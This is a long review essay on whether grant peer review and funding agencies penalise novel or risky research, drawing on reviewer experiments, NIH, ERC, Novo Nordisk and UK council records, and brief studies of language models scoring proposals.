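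Each reviewer first gave a proposal an overall score, with higher scores being better. In 723 of the reviews, the computer then showed the reviewer a made-up range of scores, such as "2–5", which it attributed to other reviewers, and asked whether she wanted to change her score. In the first competition, the range was always a few points above or below the reviewer's own score. In the second, the researchers randomly chose whether to show her low, middling or high scores.

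Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. A small control group could revise their scores without seeing any others, and nobody did.

These revisions have a modest effect on a proposal's average score. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 7, another gives it 4, and each learns that the other disagrees. If they change their scores by the amounts above, the 7 falls to 6.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45, so the average drops from 5.5 to about 5.35. In a tight competition the proposal might lose its grant because of that drop, but a single harsh review lowers the average far more than the other reviewers' reactions to it.

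Even this difference may be partly an artefact. A reviewer who has given the top score can't be shown a higher one, and a reviewer who has given the lowest can't be shown a lower one. Most of the downward revisions therefore came from reviewers who had started high, and they may have had more reason to doubt their scores. Among the 430 reviews with middling scores, which could have received either kind of information, the revisions were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, a gap that could easily be chance. When Lane and colleagues compared several of these reviews by the same person, the revisions were 0.91 down and 0.51 up, but each figure had a standard error of about 0.16. Critics probably do influence their colleagues more than enthusiasts do, but the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests.

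The reviewers' explanations make the result more plausible. In the microbiome competition, Lane and colleagues asked reviewers why they had or hadn't changed their scores. After seeing lower scores, 85% of those who explained themselves discussed the proposal's merits, mostly its weaknesses. After seeing higher scores, 74% did so, and others wrote that they trusted their own judgement. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw scores of 1–3, lowered hers to 3, and wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a factor that affects gut bacteria. She may have been right. Learning that others have found problems is a good reason to reread a proposal, and rereading can reveal real flaws.

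To see how much this might affect funding, the researchers looked at the 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. In each competition, 40% of the proposals that would have won on the original scores lost their place after the revisions. That share may be large partly because the 160 reviews cover 72 proposals, or about two reviews each, and with so few scores per proposal, a single revision can change the ranking.

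Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were, so their results do not show how reviewers react to novelty. They call the pattern conservative because it favours proposals with few weaknesses. It would contribute to a novelty penalty if novel proposals were more likely to get one very low score alongside several high ones. In the endocrine competition, however, reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores without disagreeing more about them. If reviewers already agree that a proposal deserves a 4, showing them one another's scores will change little.

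Reviewers' scores also moved closer together after they saw other reviewers' scores. The standard deviation fell from 2.18 to 1.92 in the first competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the second. Averaging removes less error when reviewers no longer judge independently, so closer agreement does not necessarily make the average score more accurate.

### What scientists prefer when they choose for themselves

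Scientists may be harsh when they review proposals but want something different when they decide what to fund. Carson and colleagues tested this with a survey that put scientists in the position of a funder. They invited more than 6,000 winners of NIH grants, and about 9% completed one of two experiments. In the first, 313 scientists ranked four projects at a time. For each project, the screen showed 30 invented scores, along with their average and standard deviation.

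A project's average score affected the scientists' choices much more than the variation in its scores did. The baseline chance of a scientist choosing a given project was 33%. Raising the project's average score by one standard deviation added 18 percentage points, while raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation added 1.8. The scientists didn't favour projects whose scores split into two opposing camps, though some reformers have proposed giving those projects priority on the theory that they are the most original.

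The scientists weighed good and bad reviews about equally. Changing one score from the middle of the scale to the worst hurt a project about as much as changing it to the best helped. This seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Lane's reviewers had already given a score when they learned that others disagreed, whereas Carson's scientists had no score of their own to defend, and no colleague would think less of them for missing a flaw.

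Scientists who knew more about a topic had a stronger preference for projects on which reviewers disagreed. For a scientist at an average distance from the project's topic, the preference for variance in scores was about a tenth as strong as the preference for a high average. It was about 16% as strong for scientists one standard deviation closer to the topic, and it almost vanished for those one standard deviation farther away. Expertise made reviewers harsher in the endocrine competition, but here it seems to make them more willing to fund a project that other reviewers have attacked. Perhaps they know which criticisms to ignore. The pattern held only among scientists who said they always opened the project's abstract. Almost half of the 313 scientists said they rarely or never did, so they were judging little more than a title and a set of numbers.

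In the second experiment, 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten. When the budget was cut, they tended to drop projects with divided scores. When it grew instead and they could add a fifth project, they didn't look for a controversial one. A budget cut may therefore make a programme more cautious, while an equal increase may not make it bolder.

The survey doesn't show that scientists like novel research. Carson and colleagues assigned the scores to the projects at random, so a project with divided scores was no more novel than any other. The scientists also risked nothing, since no grant depended on their answers. In 2023, Franzoni and Stephan were running a related experiment with an actual funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

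### Weak spots and risk

Novel proposals may also score lower because of weaknesses that often accompany novelty. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked scientists to score a fictional proposal based on comments supposedly written by another reviewer. They reported further details in a conference abstract, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*. They recruited 605 participants from the databases of the American Institute of Biological Sciences and from lists of NIH panel members. Each participant scored one version of the comments that raised no special concerns and a second version in which the applicant had little experience of leading research, there were no pilot studies, or both.

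These concerns had a very large effect. Inexperience multiplied the odds of a worse score by 15, a lack of pilot studies by about 22, and both together by about 36. For example, if 10% of reviewers would have given the ordinary version a poor score, then 63%, 71% and 80% would have given one to the three riskier versions. The estimates are imprecise, but the penalty for inexperience is substantial even at the low end of its 95% interval, which runs from 3.4 to 66. In the same example, that range corresponds to between 27% and 88% of reviewers giving a poor score.

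Reviewers' ratings of the proposal's significance and innovation were closely related to its overall score in the ordinary version, but less closely in the riskier versions. The project's potential importance apparently counted for less once reviewers had a reason to worry about whether it would work. Scores for the riskier versions were also more spread out, unlike those of novel proposals in the endocrine competition. Research risk and novelty may therefore affect a panel differently.

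Gallo and Schmaling also gave the participants a personality questionnaire that measures openness to new experiences. Openness didn't predict the scores they gave, although some reviewers were generally more lenient than others. A funder that wants to take more risks may therefore gain little by recruiting reviewers with adventurous personalities, at least if this questionnaire is a fair measure of how much scientific risk a person will accept.

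These results don't prove that reviewers are too cautious. If inexperience or missing pilot data reduces the chance of success without making success more valuable, reviewers should lower the score. To test whether reviewers dislike risk itself, an experiment would have to compare a safe project with a risky one of the same expected value. The participants also saw only a summary of someone else's opinion, so they couldn't look for strengths in the proposal that might have made up for the concerns.

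The size of the penalty still matters for novel proposals, because their authors may have neither pilot data nor a record of leading similar work. Such applicants could do badly even if reviewers liked novelty.

### Language models as reviewers

Funders have begun to use large language models to help with reviewing. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in which AI helped to screen biomedical proposals before the main review. A model that penalised novelty at this stage could remove unusual proposals before anyone had read them carefully.

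Researchers have so far mainly tested whether these systems agree with experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared models' scores with those of human reviewers for an old set of applications. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.22. The best result, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27b, a fairly small model that anyone can download. That was a little over half the correlation between human reviewers. The model saw only titles and summaries, so its scores probably reflected how applicants described their projects rather than the details of their methods. The sample was small, and stronger models might do better.

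A model's agreement with experts doesn't show that it is fair to novel work. If human reviewers undervalue novel proposals, a model that copied their judgments perfectly would too. A model that agreed with reviewers less might be fairer, or might just be worse at judging proposals.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise novelty. The models tended to rate machine learning research ideas as moderately novel, even when their written reasoning resembled that of human experts. The study reduced this tendency by reading a judgement of novelty from the model's internal calculations and feeding it back before the model gave its final answer. This method improved performance by 22.3% over strong alternatives, but it requires access to those calculations, which companies that sell models usually don't provide.

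A model that rates everything as moderately novel would be a poor source for the novelty statistic that Boudreau and colleagues want to show reviewers. It would tend to miss the most novel proposals, which lost the most points in the team's competition. This might not lower those proposals' scores. Underrating their novelty might protect them from a penalty, but it might also deny them credit in a programme meant to reward novelty.

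Language models make it easier to test how changing a proposal affects its score, because the same model can score both versions with no memory of the first, which is impossible with a human reviewer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses planned changes to proposals to evaluate reviews by language models. A test for a novelty penalty would need two versions that differ in novelty but are equally clear, feasible and important. Such a pair is difficult to write because replacing a familiar method with an unfamiliar one usually changes the chance that the project will work. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random for the same reason.

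## What the records of large funding agencies show

Experiments with grant reviewers involve a few hundred people and little or no money. Funding agencies hold records of many thousands of real decisions that affect careers and laboratories. But those proposals weren't randomly assigned to reviewers, and agencies rarely let outsiders see the applications they rejected. NIH staff can see rejected applications and their average scores. But Azoulay and Greenblatt note that staff can't see the full set of individual scores, because NIH destroys them to protect reviewers' confidentiality.

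Researchers have worked around these limits by measuring novelty in the text of proposals, in applicants' earlier papers, or in the papers that a grant eventually produced. Franzoni and Veugelers review most of these studies and conclude that they consistently show novel projects and their authors at a disadvantage. Both have a stake in that conclusion, since Franzoni co-wrote the main study of proposals and Veugelers co-wrote the main study of applicants. Azoulay and Greenblatt analysed NIH records and found that the agency renewed the more novel grants more often, which complicates the conclusion that novelty is consistently a disadvantage.

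### Equal scores, fewer grants

The best evidence on proposals comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Reviewers first score each proposal on their own, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. *Selecting for novelty*, a 2026 working paper by Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni, examines the foundation's decisions from 2012 to 2022. As Franzoni and Veugelers summarise it, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. But after the panel meeting, a novel proposal was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win a grant than a conventional one in the same call with the same budget and average score. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals, so novelty reduced an applicant's chances by about 7–9% in relative terms.

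That average probably understates the effect on the proposals the panel argued about, because a panel will fund the very best proposals and reject the worst whatever anyone says about novelty. If discussion could change the outcome for only a fifth of proposals, an average loss of 1.5 to 2 points across all proposals would mean a loss of 7.5 to 10 points for that fifth.

One of the study's measures can detect new concepts that keyword counts normally miss. Feliciani and colleagues identified proposals about topies for which the National Library of Medicine added a heading only after the proposal's date. These new ideas later caught on at least well enough to get a heading, so rejecting them is harder to defend than rejecting a proposal with an unusual pair of keywords.

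Voting rules alone can't explain the gap if individual reviewers had no objection to novelty, because in the models described earlier these rules only enlarge a penalty that individuals already apply. Novel proposals may have had more divided scores, which the averages would hide. If critics sway their colleagues more than enthusiasts do, as Lane and colleagues' experiments suggest, divided proposals will suffer more in discussion. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite the sociologist Michèle Lamont for the idea that a group that has to agree will favour proposals nobody objects to.

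Discussion changes some funding decisions, but there is little sign that it makes them more reliable. If it exposed real flaws that reviewers missed when they read alone, two panels that discussed the same proposals should end up closer together. Wang cites a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores agreed no more closely than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. Wang also cites a larger study by Carpenter and colleagues, in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a funding line, more often down than up.

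Individual reviewers may also have penalized novelty even though average scores were equal. In Boudreau and colleagues' competition, a simple comparison showed almost no novelty penalty, but a large one appeared after they adjusted for other features of the proposals. Equal scores at Novo Nordisk could hide a penalty in the same way if the novel proposals came from stronger applicants or were better written.

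A gap this small is also hard to detect. A funder whose proposals were half novel would need roughly 12,000 applications before a difference of 1.5 points was twice its standard error. A foundation that received 300 applications a year would take 40 years to collect that many, and could have the same penalty throughout without noticing it.

### How much the methods count

The way reviewers weight criteria may also put unusual proposals at a disadvantage. In another paper, which Wang dates to 2026, Franzoni and colleagues compared reviewers' scores on separate criteria to infer how much each one counted. They found that reviewers weight a proposal's methods about twice as heavily as its potential impact.

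Suppose a novel proposal gets 5 for its methods and 8 for its potential impact, and a conventional one gets 7 and 6. With equal weights, both score 6.5. If methods count double, the novel proposal scores 6.0 and the conventional one 6.7, a gap that could easily decide a close competition even if no reviewer dislikes novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite similar results from research projects at a pharmaceutical company and from a NASA robotics competition, where evaluators also emphasised feasibility.

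Giving methods more weight than impact could be sensible, because a reviewer can check whether a method suits the question but mostly has to guess at impact. However, this weighting is hard to reconcile with the results from Novo Nordisk. If reviewers there cared so much about methods, and novel proposals had weaker ones, those proposals should have received lower individual scores. Perhaps their methods were sound, or perhaps high marks for impact made up the difference.

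Proposals that cross disciplines have done badly at several agencies. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a 2016 study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, who found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal to the Australian Research Council was, the less likely it was to win a grant. At the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, Banal-Estañol and colleagues found in 2019 that interdisciplinary teams won fewer grants but tended to be more successful when they did win. Reviewers may have held these teams to a higher standard, which would explain both results. But the British council relies on panels organised by discipline, so some of these proposals may have failed because no panel saw them as its responsibility.

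### Applicants with a record of novel work

Published papers are easier to obtain than rejected proposals, so researchers in several European studies have examined whether funders favour applicants whose earlier work was novel. The most prominent study covers the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 explicitly to fund high-risk, high-gain research. In a 2025 paper, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined the ERC's decisions up to 2013 and identified applicants who had written papers citing new combinations of journals.

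According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the European Research Council chose applicants with highly novel papers less often than others, even among the most-cited researchers. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, except those at top institutions, who faced no penalty. Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that panel members will tolerate an unusual approach if they trust the applicant or the applicant's institution.

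The panels' workload may have contributed. An ERC panel has about 15 members, and those judging Starting Grants, the scheme for early-career scientists, each look at more than 100 proposals per call on average. The quickest way to narrow the pool is to check where applicants have published and how often they have been cited. In a 2017 paper, the same three researchers had found that novel work appears in journals with lower impact factors and takes longer to become highly cited, though more of it eventually does. A panel that relied on journal names and early citations would therefore mark down young researchers with novel papers, who have had less time than older applicants to collect citations, even if no member had noticed that their work was unusual.

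This explanation accounts well for the difference between younger and older applicants, but less well for why the most-cited researchers were also at a disadvantage, since their bibliometrics looked excellent. Some panel members probably objected to the work itself, or to something that tends to accompany it. The cause matters because a funder could reduce a penalty caused by bibliometrics without changing who decides. In 2022 the Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a CV template with short narratives in place of long publication lists, but Franzoni and Veugelers know of no evidence yet on whether it works.

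In 2021, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin reported a similar pattern in Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme for collaborative, interdisciplinary and potentially groundbreaking research. Scientists who had recently published papers with unusual combinations of references were more likely to apply, but less likely to win. In France, Lanoë's 2019 doctoral thesis studied national programmes for new areas. Franzoni and Veugelers write that it found researchers with a history of novel work applied more often but were no more likely to win, although their summary of the evidence lists these researchers as less likely to win. The cautious reading is that a record of novelty didn't help applicants, even in programmes meant for new areas.

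Scientists who do novel work can also have a lower success rate because more of them apply. Suppose a country has 100 scientists who do novel work and 100 who do conventional work, and the two groups are equally good. A programme is advertised as seeking unusual ideas, so the best 60 of the first group apply but only the best 30 of the second. If the panel judges everyone perfectly and funds the top 20 in each group, it funds 33% of the novel applicants and 67% of the conventional ones. In both the Swiss and French results, scientists who do novel work applied at a higher rate, which could produce the same kind of gap, so the success rates alone can't show whether the panels were fair.

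Measuring novelty by a scientist's past papers rather than by the proposal can also hide a penalty. A scientist with a record of unusual papers may send the agency her safest idea. Suppose half of the proposals from such scientists are novel, compared with 20% of everyone else's, and the panel is 10 percentage points less likely to fund a novel proposal. The two groups' success rates would then differ by only 3 percentage points.

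### Risky grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied the renewal of R01s, the standard NIH grants for scientists who run their own laboratories. They did not need rejected proposals because they started with grants that NIH had already funded. When an R01 ends, the scientist can compete for another period of funding to continue the work. The data cover 103,164 grant cycles held by 37,222 scientists between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of the cycles.

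Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures of how risky each grant was, all based on the papers that acknowledged it. The table shows differences in renewal rate from the middle 80% of grants, in percentage points. The figures are adjusted for the scientist's age, degree, gender, citations and previous funding, the institution's funding, and the review panel.

| Measure | What makes a grant count as risky | Riskiest tenth | Safest tenth | Gap |
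|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | Its most-cited and least-cited papers are far apart in citation rank | −4.4 | +5.1 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its most disruptive paper but ignore the work that paper built on | −2.2 | +8.9 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Its papers combine keywords that the scientist hadn't combined in the previous five years | −2.8 | +4.1 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Its papers combine keywords that no other project funded through the same panel that year combined | −1.3 | +2.7 | 4.0 |

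All four gaps are in the same direction, which is reassuring because the measures have different flaws and are only weakly correlated. Adjusting for the number and quality of the papers shrank some of the gaps but eliminated none.

On every measure, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost. For disruption, 80% of the gap comes from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive grants, and the most disruptive grants did somewhat better than those just below them. These figures look at least as much like a reward for steady, predictable work as a penalty for risk-taking, which is the usual complaint about panels. A scientist who takes even moderate risks loses most of that reward.

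The penalty stayed roughly constant over the period, even though competition for R01s grew. This is evidence against the common belief that a shortage of money makes panels more cautious, but only weakly so, because NIH also changed its policies over those years.

A bigger problem is that the measures are based on results. They count a scientist who planned a conventional project and stumbled on something disruptive as a risk taker, and they miss one whose bold experiment failed and left nothing to publish. Azoulay and Greenblatt also have to assume that a project that was risky in its first period was still risky when the scientist applied for more funding. In their revised abstract, they define risk taking as choosing, before the work begins, a project whose range of outcomes is wider or less well understood than that of the alternatives. That is a better definition, but the papers published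 afterwards are only indirect evidence of such a choice.

A grant can also end because its holder never applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most holders do apply. In 2015, 34.5% of renewal applications succeeded and 35.9% of all grants in their sample were renewed, so few holders can have failed to apply. But a small difference in application rates could still matter. If all scientists doing safe work applied, only 90% of those doing risky work did, and 35% of applications from each group succeeded, the renewal rates would be 35% and 31.5%. That 3.5-point gap is nearly as large as the one associated with standing out.

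Pivoting is the measure most exposed to this objection, because a scientist who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant on it instead of renewing the old one. Azoulay and Greenblatt checked whether panels were punishing scientists for departing from their original plans. They found a similar penalty when the scientist had told NIH about the change of direction in the first proposal. This rules out departure from the plan as the explanation, but scientists who pivoted may still have chosen not to renew.

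### Whether NIH was too cautious

A gap in renewal rates could reflect good judgement, so Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at newcomers and new areas of research, where they think a penalty is hardest to justify because exploration is most valuable. On most of their measures, the penalty was larger for scientists with their first R01 and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although the group of members is small and its estimates are imprecise. The penalties for pivoting and for standing out were also larger for more novel research. On the other two measures, the difference between more and less novel work was not statistically significant.

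Azoulay and Greenblatt's revised abstract reflects this difference in strength, stating that the penalty is sharper for new investigators and "tends to be sharper" for more novel research. Their argument is reasonable, but a panel could reply that a newcomer with scattered results is less likely than a veteran to rescue a difficult project, and that the extra value of exploring would have to outweigh this disadvantage.

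In their 2025 paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt also used a test that the economist Gary Becker developed for studying discrimination. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, they will renew only the strongest ones, and these should outperform the renewed safe grants. The researchers measured performance by how often patents cited the later publications. On all four measures of risk, the riskier renewed grants did better. For extreme tail outcomes, however, the result reversed when the researchers adjusted for how productive the grant had been in its first period.

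Even a clear result on this test can mislead, because the test compares averages. A few very large successes can raise the average for risky grants even if the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal would have produced nothing. Patents also measure commercial usefulness, which is only one of NIH's goals. The patent result is the least settled part of the paper. Neither the original nor the revised abstract mentions it, and Azoulay's March 2026 CV lists the paper as "Revisions requested", so its details may still change.

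### When novelty helped

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured novelty separately from risk. NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers were more novel, the opposite of what most of the European studies would suggest. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk, and adjusting for novelty hardly changed that penalty.

The measure counts keyword pairs that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years, about 8% of all pairs in the sample. A laboratory that joined a fashionable topic two years after it emerged would score as novel. Azoulay and Greenblatt obtained similar results when they counted only pairs from the past year. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a topic can become popular within a year. They suggest that a cautious agency may favour "safe" novelty, meaning projects that look innovative but are likely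 to work.

Another study of NIH suggests the opposite. In a 2020 paper, Packalen and Bhattacharya examined papers that acknowledged NIH funding, for grants up to 2006, and dated the ideas in them by when each keyword first came into use. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the study found that NIH was most likely to support work on ideas that were 7 to 10 years old, and less likely to support work on older or newer ones. It also found that NIH's support for the newest ideas had declined over several decades.

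Some of that age could come from the time it takes to win a grant and publish. If an idea appears in 2000, a scientist may need until 2002 to collect early results and until 2004 to win a grant, and her papers may come out between 2006 and 2008. The idea is then 6 to 8 years old, even if nobody on the panel preferred mature topics. This delay can't by itself explain why support for new ideas declined, unless scientists also began to wait longer for funding.

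The two NIH studies are compatible if panels like new combinations of established ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt count recent pairs of keywords, which can include pairs of old keywords, while Packalen and Bhattacharya look at the age of each idea. A scientist who applies a ten-year-old technique to a disease it has never been used on would do well in both studies, but one who proposes the technique in its first year might not.

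Reviewers may also be more open to novelty once they can see results. A renewal panel reads about work that has already succeeded well enough to be published in journals. Journal reviewers also see results, and in a study of 49 journals by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), which Wang cites, they disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones.

That finding may not apply to grant panels. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the researchers have shown that the experiment could be done. Many of the novel projects that failed never became papers, and researchers may have dropped the weakest of the rest. A panel also risks more than a journal editor, since funding a novel proposal commits years of salaries, while accepting a novel paper risks a few pages and some embarrassment. Reviewers could therefore be relaxed about novel papers and still be nervous about novel proposals.

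The results from Europe are an exception. ERC panels also saw finished work, in the form of applicants' publication records, and a history of novel work still counted against them. But ERC panels were using old papers to judge a new project, while NIH's renewal panels were deciding whether to continue an existing one. A successful unconventional paper is better evidence that its own line of research works than that the author's next idea will.

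### Why the records can't settle the cause

Every study of agency records compares proposals or people that differ in more than novelty. Researchers adjust for differences they can see, such as age, past citations and budget size, but they can't adjust for a careless methods section they haven't read or a reputation known to everyone on the panel. Azoulay and Greenblatt estimate that these hidden factors would have to matter at least as much as all the visible ones to explain away the risk penalty. That is reassuring if the visible factors include most of what panels care about, but they may not. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as robust associations and don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

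Adjustment can also remove part of the effect a researcher is looking for. Risky projects may produce fewer papers, and panels may reject them for that reason. If the researcher adjusts for the number of papers, she compares risky grants only with equally productive safe ones, which hides much of the penalty. If she doesn't adjust, she may mistake a weak scientist for one who takes risks. Azoulay and Greenblatt report the results with and without the adjustment, which is about the most these data allow.

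The Novo Nordisk study comes closest to isolating the panel's contribution because it compares proposals with the same average reviewer score. Anything the reviewers noticed and scored correctly therefore can't explain the remaining gap. But the panel may have known things that the average left out, including the written comments behind each score. To settle the matter, a funder would have to send the same proposals to two groups, one that discusses them and one that follows the scores, and compare the novel proposals each would fund. Even this would show only whether discussion hurts novel proposals. To learn whether it hurts the ones worth funding, the funder would also need to know what the projects would have achieved.

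### Projects that nobody proposes

These records cover only submitted proposals. Scientists who expect panels to reject unusual ideas may not submit them, so an agency could treat every proposal fairly and still receive mostly conventional ones.

The clearest evidence of this comes from the ERC's rejected applicants. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan compared how the novelty of researchers' papers changed after they won or lost a grant. They found no significant effect for established scientists, but early-career winners went on to produce more novel work relative to the losers. Franzoni and Veugelers explain that part of this early-career difference arose because the losers cut back on highly novel work. For example, if the share of highly novel papers stayed at 20% for winners but fell from 20% to 14% for losers, the comparison would credit the grant with a 6-point benefit even though the winners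 had not changed.

The researchers think that rejected applicants chose safer topics to prepare for their next application. This fits the finding that the decline in novelty occurred among applicants who had reached the second stage of review and could still reapply. Another explanation is that they lacked money. Novel projects can take longer and fail more often, and a young scientist without a large grant may be unable to afford them even if she doesn't plan to reapply. Panels more generous to novel work would address the first cause, while small grants without conditions might be enough for the second.

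Fast Grants, a privately financed programme that began in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research quickly, surveyed the scientists it had supported. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% said they would change their research programmes significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. The changes included more ambitious work, new topics, and tests of hypotheses that others considered unlikely to succeed.

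The figure is striking, but it is easy to read too much into it. It comes from people who had just benefited from an alternative to the usual agencies, and they could imagine themselves as bolder without taking any risk. Funders also impose deadlines, paperwork and restrictions on topics, so the figure does not show that fear of conservative reviewers holds back 78% of scientists.

Evidence from academic careers is somewhat better, because it concerns what people do. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research, including a 2025 study by Tripodi and colleagues, in which scholars moved further from their earlier subjects and produced more novel work after they got tenure and could no longer lose their jobs over a failed project. They also cite Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, who found that doctoral students pick up their supervisors' attitudes to risk and keep them for ten years after training,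 even when they change institutions and topics. Students on grant-funded projects were less likely to take risks. If an agency became more willing to fund risky research, it might therefore take a long time to receive riskier proposals.

Some scientists seek funding for their unusual ideas elsewhere. In Japan, Wang, Lee and Walsh found in 2018 that creative interdisciplinary research relied more often on universities' internal funding than on competitive grants. If such money is available, a novelty penalty at one agency does less damage. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that winning an NIH grant leads to only about one additional paper over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants find other support. But they warn that when one funder is as dominant as NIH, scientists may write proposals to suit its preferences and then send the same cautious proposals to other funders.

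## Whether novel and low-scored work turns out better or worse

A funder makes a mistake when it rejects a novel project that would have been worth more than one it funded. Nobody can observe the results of research that never happened, but economists can look for signs of the mistake with an outcome test, which compares how novel and conventional projects that only just won a grant turn out. Suppose a panel judges expected value accurately but requires 7 points from novel proposals and 5 from conventional ones. The novel projects that barely pass will be worth about 7 on average, and the conventional ones about 5, so the panel would have done better to lower the bar for novel proposals and raise it for conventional ones. If instead the two groups turn out equally well, the panel used the same bar for both, and novel proposals failed more often because fewer of them were worth funding.

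Researchers usually don't know which proposals barely won funding, so they compare averages across all the projects a funder supported, as Azoulay and Greenblatt did with renewed NIH grants. These averages can mislead in either direction, as two hypothetical review panels show.

| Panel | Value of funded conventional projects | Value of funded novel projects | Averages | Projects that barely passed |
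|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: a bar of 5 for both | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 20 | 6 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Biased: a bar of 5 for conventional, 7 for novel | 5, 9, 13 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 and 8 | 5 and 7 |

The fair panel looks biased against novelty because one of its novel projects was a great success. The biased panel looks slightly too generous to novelty, even though it rejects novel projects worth 6 and funds a conventional one worth 5.

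Luck also makes the comparison difficult. Suppose each novel project has a 7% chance of a result worth 100, making it worth 7 on average, while each reliable project is worth 5. A funder would need results from about 650 novel projects before the 2-point advantage was twice its standard error. Few programmes fund that many novel projects, let alone that many that barely passed review.

### Diverse teams in Britain

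Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, call a funder biased against a type of team if such teams are less likely to win a grant but more likely to succeed with one. They applied this standard to 17,835 applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council from teams that included engineers at 40 British universities. They measured success for 1,453 grants from 2005–2007, counting a project as successful if citations to its papers, adjusted for field and year, put it in the top quarter.

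The council funded 28.3% of applications from very diverse teams and 37.2% from very uniform ones, although the two groups had similar average citations, seniority and experience of applying. The very diverse teams were above the median in their range of fields, the share of members with PhDs from other universities, and the variation in members' citation records.

The evidence that diverse teams did better is less consistent. Projects were more successful when the leader's colleagues had published in fields where the leader hadn't, but this result is significant only at the 10% level and disappears when the model includes the other kinds of diversity. Differences in members' citation records reduced a team's chance of funding but had no detectable effect on success.

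The results for where researchers trained are firmer. Teams of people with PhDs from outside Britain and the United States did worse in the competition than teams who had trained at their own university, but better afterwards. Roughly converted, the estimates imply that an otherwise average team of these outsiders had a 26% chance of funding instead of 34%, and a 45% chance of reaching the top quarter instead of 25%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the council undervalued outsiders than that it undervalued interdisciplinary research.

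Counting only the top quarter also favours teams with variable results. Suppose two kinds of project have the same average value, but the second kind's results are spread 50% more widely. If 25% of the first kind pass some high mark, about 33% of the second kind will too, and more of the second kind will also do very badly. A higher success rate on this measure is therefore evidence of a mistake only if the funder is looking for breakthroughs.

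Banal-Estañol and colleagues also tried to correct for having results from funded projects only. They used quarterly changes in the council's overall acceptance rate, which affect a team's chance of a grant but presumably not the quality of its work. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether selection had distorted the findings.

Most of the funding penalty for diversity disappeared when a full professor led the team. There was no sign that diversity helped professors' projects more than other people's, so the council had no obvious reason to be more lenient with professors. But this comparison of results covers only 428 projects and could easily have missed a difference. The researchers also had no measure of the proposals' novelty, so their findings are only indirect evidence about it.

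### How novel papers fare

Studies of published papers measure novelty directly. In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers that cite new pairs of journals. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, these papers received more citations on average than others. They were more likely to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few citations or none. Arts and colleagues likewise found that papers with new ideas attract more citations.

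These studies include only projects that produced a paper, so a higher average citation count for novel papers does not by itself show that reviewers are wrong to mark novelty down, even if citations measure value fairly. Funders also pay for the projects that produce no paper, so they need to compare the average per project. Suppose 50 of 100 novel projects lead to a paper, with 30 citations each, and 90 of 100 conventional projects do, with 20 citations each. The novel papers have more citations on average, but the average per project is 15 for novel projects and 18 for conventional ones.

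A 2015 study by Foster and colleagues examined research on chemical relationships that nobody had explored before. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the study found that such work was more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail, often enough that scientists could expect more reward from safer topics. This explains why a scientist might avoid novel work, but it is weaker evidence that a funder should, because science as a whole may gain more from a discovery than the discoverer gets in citations.

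The most novel work isn't the most successful either. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) found that the most-cited papers mostly cite journals that often appear together in reference lists, along with a few unusual pairs. Reviewers in the endocrine competition also preferred moderate novelty, and they may have had a good sense of which proposals would succeed. Readers may also share reviewers' tastes and ignore very strange papers regardless of merit.

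Scientists who change direction do worse still. In 2025, Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty", in which the impact of researchers' new work declines more steeply the further they move from their previous work. The penalty seems to have grown over time. NIH was less likely to renew grants whose holders had pivoted, and the pivot penalty suggests that it may have had good reason. But work that is new to a scientist isn't necessarily new to science. A chemist who takes up a crowded topic in neuroscience has pivoted a long way without doing anything novel, and her papers may do badly because she lacks training or contacts in the field. The pivot penalty is therefore a better reason to be cautious about newcomers to a topic than about novel ideas.

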